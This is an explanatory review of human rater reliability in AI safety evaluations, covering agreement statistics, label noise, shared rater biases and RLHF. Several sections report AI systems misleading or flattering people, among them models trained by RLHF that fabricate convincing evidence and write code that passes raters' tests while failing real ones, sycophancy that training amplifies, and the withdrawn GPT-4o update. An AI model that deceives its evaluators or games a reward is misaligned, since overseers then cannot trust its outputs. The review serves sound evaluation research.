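| All scores pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 | 11 |

Every single-rater ICC is well below 0.40, the threshold for "fair" on Cicchetti's scale. The two harm factors, which matter most for a safety claim, have two of the three lowest ICCs. The pooled ICC of 0.269 is higher than six of the eight factors' separate ICCs, probably because pooling also counts differences between factors. If all three psychiatrists score boundaries lower than relevance, that counts as agreement, but it doesn't help tell a good response from a bad one.

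Alpha for boundaries, which covers how clearly a response states the chatbot's limits, is −0.203 because the psychiatrists used different parts of the scale. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Psychiatrist A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. Two scores for the same response always come from different psychiatrists, whereas two scores drawn from the whole pool sometimes come from the same psychiatrist and so tend to be closer together. Observed disagreement is then greater than chance disagreement, which makes alpha negative. This doesn't mean the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders. The ICC is slightly positive, so their rankings were faintly similar.

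The harm scores are harder to interpret because Jafari and colleagues contradict themselves about the scale. They describe 5 as the best score on every factor in the rubric, but when discussing the results they treat a high harm score as meaning more harm. Psychiatrist C averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, which means C thought the responses almost harmless if high scores are good, or extremely dangerous if high scores mean more harm. Almost harmless seems more likely for answers from leading commercial chatbots, but it would undermine the paper's account of C as the strictest rater throughout.

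The low ICCs for harm would also be less alarming if most harm scores were close to 5, for the same reason that kappa falls when nearly every item gets the same label. In an extreme case from *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians checked the labels GPT-5.2 had given to 80 health questions. They agreed on whether a label was reasonable 92 to 95% of the time, but kappa was 0.00 to 0.18 because they accepted nearly all the labels. The harm ICCs therefore don't show that the psychiatrists would disagree about a blatantly dangerous response. This doesn't make the result for boundaries less alarming, because A's average there was 1.69 points above C's.

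Raters disagreed more on some of the most dangerous topics. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. The distance was 0.60 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Disagreement was as high for responses to users with hallucinations as for the suicide responses, although according to the abstract it was highest for suicide and self-harm. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.26 points), but it is small on a five-point scale. Still, a developer who reports one reliability figure for all topics may overstate how well raters agree on responses about suicide.

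In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three different outlooks. A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed responses that did no harm even if they did little good. B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a user close the chat and never try again. C cared most about cultural context and the variety of people who might be reading. C gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

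This accounts for most of C's 2s. Of the 170 responses that A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave 163 a 2. C very consistently applied a clear rule, but it was different from A's. B said "There's no blood test for a good response" and doubted that there was a correct answer to find.

### Would more psychiatrists help?

Averaging ratings improves reliability to some extent. With three psychiatrists, the pooled ICC rises from 0.269 to 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525, and 11 psychiatrists would bring it to 0.80. Reaching 0.80 for severity of harm would take 18 psychiatrists, and few developers are likely to pay that many to read every response.

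Even then, the average would depend on who was on the panel. If someone with A's standards replaced C on the three-person panel, the average score for boundaries would rise by about 0.56 points (1.69 / 3) for the same responses. Rating a hundred times as many responses wouldn't remove this difference, because C is stricter than A on nearly all of them. In a larger panel, each member's standards affect the average less, and if the members are a random sample of psychiatrists, the panel's average approaches the profession's as the panel grows. But the profession's average could still be wrong, and the average of a panel recruited from one clinic may not approach it at all.

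Comparing two models with the same panel avoids this problem if each psychiatrist is equally strict with both. But the psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries by 0.92 points for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Grok-4, so which model looks better on this factor could depend on who is rating. For the same reason, a reliability figure from one model's responses may not hold for another model.

The study has clear limits. It had only three raters, all trained in the United States and chosen partly for their differing specialties and outlooks. That makes sense for testing whether experts can disagree, but it probably produced more disagreement than there would have been among three colleagues from one department. The rubric was new, and the psychiatrists saw single replies to invented messages, without the history they would have for a patient. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and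 ask for replication with other panels, which seems right. The result shows that reliability can be very poor even with qualified raters, a written rubric and a calibration session, so a developer can't assume that these make ratings reliable.

They also doubt that more calibration would have helped, since long discussion might produce conformity instead of independent judgments. This argument is more convincing for the psychiatrists' values than for the scores, because a rubric that specified whether a response must identify itself as coming from an AI would have removed much of the disagreement between A and C over boundaries.

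### Do raters agree with themselves?

Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists being inconsistent. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of inconsistency in two public datasets: PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which they score how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. It compares the scores one person gave to two very similar items and counts a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

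The PluriHarms figure overstates how inconsistent raters are, because in four of its seven pairs of prompts, one prompt really was more harmful than the other, and a careful rater should have scored them differently. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

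In PRISM, some people rated the same exchange more than once. One gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot that answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. Of the 44 repeats with large differences, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as answers with no real opinion behind them. People probably have no settled view on how good a greeting is, and their inconsistency about it hardly matters for safety. Another 14 involved responses that someone could reasonably see in two ways, such as a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one rater scored 87 and then 54. Safety ratings are more likely to be inconsistent for this second reason.

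Inconsistent raters also gave different answers from consistent ones. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A developer could therefore change nearly one label in five just by removing raters.

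The new labels aren't necessarily better. A rater who gives 100 to anything alarming will look perfectly consistent, while one who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary. This may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Dropping raters at random would also flip some close votes, so inconsistency may not account for the whole 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

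They also tested whether demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted who would be inconsistent. These traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't solve the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person. Developers can check for inconsistency by showing raters a few items twice, which costs little. If raters often contradict themselves, the instructions or the items need work before anyone interprets disagreement between raters as a difference of principle.

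### Studies with high agreement

Several studies from 2026 found much better agreement, including one on a subject as delicate as Jafari's. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) describes seven yes-or-no questions about chatbot responses to users with psychosis, such as whether the response validates the user's delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the questions. Two raters with no clinical training then answered them for 64 responses (448 judgments each) and reached a kappa of 0.80.

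*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that operate a phone. Two experts judged whether an agent's next step was safe, unsafe or of no use either way, following a written protocol for what the agent may do without asking the user. For example, if downloading a song requires a paid subscription, stopping to ask is safe and tapping "subscribe" is unsafe. The experts agreed on 86% of 158 representative outputs (kappa 0.78) and 85% of 40 borderline outputs (kappa 0.75).

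*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) used human labels to test a system for detecting unsafe responses. Three people labeled responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They followed a policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and reached a kappa of 0.79. Bentley's clinicians, whose reliability was 0.77 on conversations about suicide risk, also belong in this group.

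The next table also includes two smaller studies. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five people judged 30 AI responses about contested historical events. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three doctoral students in health informatics scored replies to health misinformation. The rows use different agreement coefficients, so small gaps between them mean little.

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Result |
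|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Eight factors from 1 to 5, mental-health responses | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Paid labelers | Better of two summaries | 72% agreement, kappa about 0.44 |
| *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* | 5 people | Responses about contested history | AC1 0.56 |
| *Ask or Answer* | 3 doctoral students | Graded scores, grouped in half-point steps | Scott's pi (close to kappa) 0.63 to 0.78 |
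| Tang and colleagues | 2 experts | Safe, unsafe or no useful action | Kappa 0.75 to 0.78 |
| Suleymanov and colleagues | 3 people | Responses to jailbreaks, under a written policy | Kappa 0.79 |
| Reese and colleagues | 2 people without clinical training | Seven yes-or-no questions, psychosis responses | Kappa 0.80 |

### Clear rules, easy responses or selected raters?

Clear rules are the obvious explanation for the gap. Reese's raters had no clinical training but agreed far more than Jafari's psychiatrists, and they were answering narrower questions. Agreement can be even higher when the question is written for one prompt. Reese and colleagues cite a study by Moore and colleagues in which two raters checking such questions reached a kappa of 0.96.

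Raters can still disagree on yes-or-no questions. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read research papers and recorded whether each one reported certain facts about its human raters, such as how many there were. Trained readers agreed with the lead researchers' yes-or-no answers only 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. *Ask or Answer* shows that raters can also agree well on graded scales. Agreement probably depends more on whether two people would look for the same thing in the text than on the format. For example, it is easier to see whether a response recommends a doctor than whether it is empathetic.

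The difficulty of the items also has a large effect. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers did the same kind of task throughout, but agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% on the easiest, or 0.30 and 0.60 after correcting for chance. Some of the responses to jailbreaks were probably easy to judge, since raters have little to disagree about when a model writes out harmful instructions in full. Agreement hardly fell on Tang's borderline outputs, which is evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. But there were only 40 of these outputs, so true agreement on them could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 93%.

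Agreement also rises when raters are selected for it or discuss their judgments, two practices Krippendorff warns about. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labelers for agreement, whereas Jafari deliberately recruited psychiatrists with different outlooks. The summarization researchers reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed. Reese's team tested draft questions on three practice cases and rewrote the ones with poor agreement. This is a sensible way to develop a rubric, but the resulting kappa applies to people who have had the same preparation.

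Part of Reese's 0.80 may also come from pooling the seven questions. Suppose, as an extreme example, that two raters answer two questions at random, each saying yes to the first 95% of the time and to the second 5% of the time. They agree on 90.5% of the answers to each question, and kappa is zero for both. If a researcher pools the answers, half of them are yes, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.81. Reese's raters were certainly not answering at random, but a separate kappa for each question would be more informative. When Reese and colleagues compared a panel of three AI judges with the human consensus, kappa was 0.97 on whether a response failed to recommend professional help and 0.34 on whether it embellished a delusion. Human raters may well find the second question harder too.

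None of these studies had the same raters judge the same responses with a loose rubric and then a strict one, so they don't show exactly how much of the gap each cause explains. For mental health, rules probably explain the largest part. Bentley's clinicians and Jafari's psychiatrists were both experts judging dangerous subjects, so neither expertise nor an easy topic explains the difference.

However, stricter rules have the drawback of settling some disagreements before the rating starts. One of Reese's questions marks a response down if it gives a user with psychosis any practical advice beyond a referral, while Jafari's rubric awards points for practical next steps. Two raters could agree perfectly that a response contains such advice, and it would still lose marks in one study and gain them in the other. A kappa of 0.80 shows that people can apply Reese's rule consistently. Clinicians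 would have to defend the rule itself on other grounds, and whether one rule should replace their differing views is a separate question.

### Many studies report no agreement figure

These results come only from studies that measured and published rater agreement. Mei and colleagues reviewed 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long AI-written text. Only 46% of the papers reported how well the raters agreed, or 51% of those with more than one rater. Dialogue systems were the most common subject, but 26 papers were about safety and jailbreaks.

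Leaving out the agreement figure can be reasonable, for example when raters discuss every item until they reach a joint answer. But only about 30% of the papers explained how they resolved disagreements. Among the papers that gave the numbers, the typical evaluation had three raters and 170 samples. No paper had calculated in advance how many samples it needed.

A larger audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labeling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers described how they recruited raters for 90% of the tasks, but mentioned training them for only 19% and released the instructions for 34%. Reporting was worse when people were evaluating a model than when they were building a dataset, and papers often omitted how much raters agreed. Jafari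 and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found the same gap in most major RLHF papers.

Researchers have every reason to report a kappa of 0.80, but they may rewrite the rubric or leave the number out if they get 0.30. Published figures are therefore probably higher than the figures across all studies. This makes 0.80 a poor guess for a safety evaluation that gives no figure, though a missing figure doesn't mean that agreement was low.

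The omission matters more now that researchers also use human ratings to check automated graders. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used them this way.

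## Can raters agree and still be wrong?

Raters can agree and still be wrong. In the invented example, A and B both passed six unsafe responses. Shared errors matter even more once a developer trains a model on the ratings, because an error that most raters make becomes part of the training target.

### Random errors

Suppose a share *p* of careful raters prefer response A to response B, and random errors flip each recorded label with probability *e*. A label favors A if the rater preferred A and no flip occurred, or if the rater preferred B and a flip did. The share of labels favoring A is therefore

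*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = (1 − 2*e*)*p* + *e*

If 25% of labels are flipped, a 90:10 preference appears as 70:30. Raters who guess on half of the comparisons have the same effect, because half of their guesses are wrong, which flips 25% of all labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models careless raters this way.

The two responses stay in the right order as long as errors flip fewer than half of the labels. On the Bradley–Terry scale, A's lead shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.85, so training still pushes the chatbot toward A, but less strongly. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, ideal training against it produces a better chatbot than the starting one, even if the gaps between scores are wrong.

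The paper's argument that a reward model can learn this order from noisy labels assumes that the majority preference always matches true quality, that any pair of responses could appear in the data, and that errors flip fewer than half of the labels in either direction. One of the paper's examples of one-sided error is a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's. That rater violates the third assumption, because they are wrong every time GPT-3.5's answer is better.

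More data makes up for random flips, but the price rises steeply. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed that the trained model's shortfall from the best possible model is at most on the order of

1/(1 − 2*e*) × √(*d*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of labels and *d* the number of adjustable parameters. At 25% flips, 1/(1 − 2*e*) is 2, so a developer needs four times as many labels to get the same guarantee. At 45% flips it is 10, and the developer needs 100 times as many. The proof assumes that flips are equally likely on every comparison, that the developer knows the flip rate and corrects for it, and that the model has a much simpler form than a real chatbot. It is a guide to how the cost grows, not a way to calculate the size of a real dataset.

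The experiments in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) fit this pattern. When the noise rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 points lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower performance by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a noise rate of 45% and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

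Even when raters' errors are random, a finite dataset leaves the reward model imperfect, and a chatbot trained hard enough will exploit the imperfections. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this with a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. As training moved the chatbot away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the largest possible gain from training grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* measures how far training has moved the model. Once *K* passes log *M*, further training adds nothing and may do harm. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the largest gain the data allows by only about 22%. The formula closely fitted their experiments, in which a large reward model supplied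 up to 300,000 comparisons. It also holds for noisy labels if the errors are independent.

### Errors that raters share

The assumption that raters make independent errors fails when they share a bias. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot can either correct it or endorse it. The correction is 1 point better on the Bradley–Terry scale, so careful raters choose it 73% of the time. Suppose also that all raters unconsciously give an extra 1.5 points to a response that endorses what the user said. The endorsement is then 0.5 points ahead and wins 62% of comparisons. Collecting more labels from the same raters makes the 62% estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

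The standard RLHF objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e<sup>β*r*</sup>, where *r* is its reward and β is the strength of the optimization, then rescales the probabilities to add to 1. In the table, the chatbot starts by endorsing the false belief 20% of the time.

| | Careful raters | Careful raters with 25% random flips | Raters with a shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
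| Two raters agree | 61% | 53% | 53% |
| Endorses the belief, no optimization | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 8% | 14% | 29% |
| β = 4 | 0.5% | 4% | 65% |
| β = 8 | Under 0.1% | 0.6% | 93% |

Agreement is about 53% with either random flips or the shared bias. A developer who knew only that figure couldn't tell whether more training would nearly eliminate the false endorsements or make them nearly universal. A stronger bias would raise agreement. If raters gave endorsements 3 extra points, they would agree with one another 79% of the time, compared with 61% for careful raters.

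Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimization makes endorsements of false beliefs more common exactly when the starting model's responses that endorse a false belief have a higher e<sup>β*r*</sup>, on average, than its other responses. The starting model must therefore already endorse false beliefs sometimes. The proof assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and that training is perfect, conditions that real systems only approximate.

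Raters can favor endorsements over corrections in most comparisons without training the model to endorse more. When optimization is weak, the direction of the model's change depends on the average log-odds of raters' choices between the two. Suppose raters favor the endorsement 55:45 in nine pairs out of ten and the correction 95:5 in the tenth. The average still favors the correction, because the one strong preference outweighs the nine mild ones. Raters who strongly prefer corrections in the worst cases can therefore offset their own mild bias, at least on similar prompts.

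A developer can't measure a bias that raters share from their comparisons alone. Suppose three raters favor longer responses by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 points. Their choices would look the same if longer responses really were 0.3 points better and the raters' biases were 0, 0.2 and 0.4. *BA-DPO* (2026) makes the general point that preference data determine raters' biases only up to a common offset. Someone has to use other evidence to decide which features are bias and which are quality.

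Raters may also share a bias because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to judge responses differently, and that colleagues under the same strain may shift in the same direction. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, not a finding. If it is right, measuring agreement between those colleagues wouldn't reveal the shift.

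### Do raters reward sycophancy?

The best-studied bias that raters may share is a preference for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27% (for Llama 2).

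To find out whether raters were partly responsible, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored more truthful responses.

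The team also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access compared only the explained corrections with the sycophantic replies, and they also chose the sycophantic reply more often as the misconceptions got harder.

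This test was deliberately severe because a reward model had selected each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts. The Claude 2 reward model was also trained partly on AI judgments, so not all of its mistakes come from the raters.

Stronger optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses reduced two forms. Shapira and colleagues' theory allows for both results, because the effect depends on whether endorsement or correction scores higher on a given prompt. In their experiments, public reward models gave higher average scores to endorsements of a false belief on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

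Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta have since questioned how strongly raters prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They used an automated grader to score how far responses validated the user in three datasets, then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less validating response from the share in which they preferred the more validating one. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries to study differences in values. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

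The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Whether raters reward sycophancy therefore seems to depend on who they are, what they see and what the developer asks them to do. A developer controls all of these, which is encouraging, but finding that raters in one project don't reward sycophancy is weak evidence that raters in another won't.

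Even a weak preference may be harmful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer responses. It also lists reward model biases towards overconfidence and certain answer positions and writing styles. It warns that correcting one bias can redirect the optimization towards another.

Sycophancy also has sources other than raters. Sharma and colleagues found some of it before reinforcement learning began. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models just by placing a matching user profile before the question.

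### Answers that mislead raters

Sycophancy appeals to a preference that raters already have. Training can also teach a model to hide its mistakes from them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers: answering a question about a long passage and arguing for the answer, and writing a program.

Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to questions, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Raters were paid more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. For question answering, the team tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar answers and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on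 whether the program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
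| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the reward model trained on similar answers, raters did worse than chance when choosing between two options. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF than before.

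The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that raters wrote but only 27% of the official tests. The original model's program passed 58% of the official tests but usually failed the first test a rater wrote.

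When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled raters far less often when it was wrong. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the raters had limited time, so the exact percentages may not apply to today's chatbots or to clinicians with more time. But a more capable model could be better at sounding right, so testing small models doesn't necessarily overstate the problem.

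A change of this size could make a new model look safer when it isn't. Suppose raters never flag a safe response, but miss 41% of unsafe responses from an old model and 65% from a new one. The new model will appear to give 41% fewer unsafe responses even if both models give them at the same rate. Nothing indicates that this happened when OpenAI's clinicians compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, but their agreement figure can't rule it out.

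For this reason, a developer can't assume that reliability measured on the training data holds for the trained model's responses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, and raters correctly flag 90 of those but also wrongly flag 90 of the 900 safe ones. If training removes every kind of response that the raters flagged, 820 remain, and 10 of them are unsafe. The unsafe rate has fallen from 10% to 1.2%.

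How well the same raters check the 820 depends on why they missed those 10. If the misses were careless slips, the raters will probably catch nine of the 10 this time. If the misses came from a shared blind spot, the raters will catch none, and their sensitivity will have fallen from 90% to zero even though they agree perfectly about all 10. RLHF filters responses less neatly than this, but it also favors the ones that raters tend to approve. A developer therefore needs to test raters again on responses from the model that the safety claim is about.

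### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model sycophantic. The rollout ran from April 24 to April 25. By April 27, OpenAI had seen that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

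The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that several changes, including this one, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favor more agreeable responses, and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI had earlier written in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." The thumbs ratings probably contributed, but this is unproven because OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

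Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks didn't test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and decided to launch the update.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's trials with small groups of users measure thumbs ratings, choices between responses and usage patterns, and OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings as a reward when training the update. If users tend to reward agreement, both the training and the trial would favor a more agreeable model. The testers' impressions were vaguer and came from fewer people, but they didn't depend on users' ratings.

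OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests, treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

### Tests for bias

Each test in this table detects some biases and misses others.

| Test | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer items: add responses whose correct verdict is already established | Missed failures and false alarms, even if all raters make them | Failures unlike the ones included, and errors in the established verdicts |
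| Blinding: hide which model wrote each response | Favoritism towards a model or developer, if raters also judge some responses with the names showing | Preferences for a model's style |
| Randomized order | Preference for whichever response comes first or second | Any bias that depends on the responses themselves |
| Repeated items | Inconsistency, and drift over a shift or a project | A bias that stays the same |
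| Comparison across rater groups | Biases that differ between, say, clinicians and users | Biases that all the groups share |
| Raters independent of the developer | Errors that come from the developer's selection, training or incentives | Biases common among raters everywhere |
| Checks against real outcomes | Ratings that don't predict harm | Harms that are rare, delayed or never recorded |

Items with known answers are the most direct test of whether raters are correct, because they measure sensitivity and specificity instead of agreement. The items should come from the trained model, or at least imitate its most convincing failures, because raters who catch every crude mistake from an older model may still miss a newer model's subtler ones. To compare two models, the developer needs the raters' error rates on each model separately.

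Establishing the correct verdict is the difficult part, as with any reference standard. An opinion piece in the Hindustan Times describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. Reviewers might disagree about whether that response passes. Someone has to decide whether it is a failure before anyone can use it as a known-answer item.

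Blinding raters and randomizing the order of responses take little effort. If raters choose the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time, a model whose response always comes first gets a 60% win rate even though its responses are no better. If each model's response comes first half the time, the 60% and 40% average to 50%, and the bias becomes random noise. The developer can also measure the bias by comparing a model's win rates in the two positions.

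Neither precaution helps when the bias is towards something in the response itself. Wen's raters didn't know which model they were judging and were misled anyway. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) describes tools that search rating data for traits that raters reward, such as length or tone, and compare the results across experts, non-experts and AI graders. These tools can show that raters favor longer responses, but not whether those responses were better.

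Repeating items mainly measures whether raters contradict themselves, but it can also detect a shift like the one Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose if raters see the same items early and late in their work. Random inconsistency would move the verdicts in both directions, while strain that makes raters more lenient would move most of them the same way.

Comparing groups of raters is most useful when the groups are likely to be wrong for different reasons. A developer's staff, contractors it screened for agreement with that staff, and clinicians who helped write its ideal responses aren't very independent of one another.

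Raters may also reward sycophancy more when they wrote the prompts themselves, because they may share the mistaken belief in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it. Using raters who didn't write the prompts wouldn't solve the problem completely, since Sharma's crowdworkers judged replies to other people's misconceptions and still sometimes chose the sycophantic reply.

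Raters also need to be independent of the AI whose work they are checking. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 people, most of whom labeled the themes in quotes from community discussions about COVID-19 vaccines. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When raters worked unaided, a majority of the five raters for each quote chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. When they saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81 to 87%, and the share of GPT-4's labels that all five chose rose from 8% to between 28 and 38%. The suggestions made raters more confident but didn't save time.

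The suggestions also made GPT-4 appear more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues treated the majority's labels as the correct answers and calculated GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided raters and 0.79 against the raters who had seen the suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. The unaided raters found one theme, basing decisions on data, in four quotes, while the aided raters found it in 19.

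The themes were open to interpretation, so some suggestions may have improved the raters' labels. Experts might also be harder to sway than these crowdworkers. But Schroeder and colleagues show that people who review an AI's verdicts can agree well with one another, and with the AI, simply because they all saw the same suggestion. A developer who uses human labels to validate an automated grader should therefore collect those labels before the raters see the grader's verdicts. Telling raters that the suggestions came from an AI isn't enough, since the 81 to 87% range includes a group that was told.

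Real outcomes are the only check in the table that doesn't rest on someone's opinion of the response, but they are also the hardest to use. A user who comes to harm after a conversation may have been at high risk already, and a developer may never learn what happened to most users. Serious harms may also be too rare to compare between two versions of a model. A developer can still use complaints, incident reports and follow-up studies of consenting users to check whether the responses that raters flagged led to more harm than the ones they passed. If there is no difference in a large enough sample of comparable users, the raters may be agreeing about something other than safety.

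## Must raters agree when they hold different values?

Raters should mostly agree when they apply the same written rule, but they don't have to when they give their own opinion of what is safe. A developer who requires agreement on those opinions may only be measuring how similar the raters are.

The main objection to agreement thresholds is that kappa and alpha treat every difference between two raters as error, even if both read the response carefully and differ only in their views about harm. The easiest way to pass a threshold is then to recruit like-minded people. Suppose 70% of raters consistently apply one rule, 30% apply a stricter one, and the stricter rule flags an additional 40% of all responses as unsafe. Two raters picked at random agree 83% of the time. If the developer drops the stricter raters, agreement rises to 100% and the average unsafe rate falls by 12 percentage points,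 although the model hasn't changed.

### A hundred opinions of each conversation

Most rating projects use three to five people per conversation, too few to show how opinion divides. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single yes made the overall rating "unsafe." The study removed 19 people whose work looked careless, which left 104. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used a version of the dataset with 112 raters.

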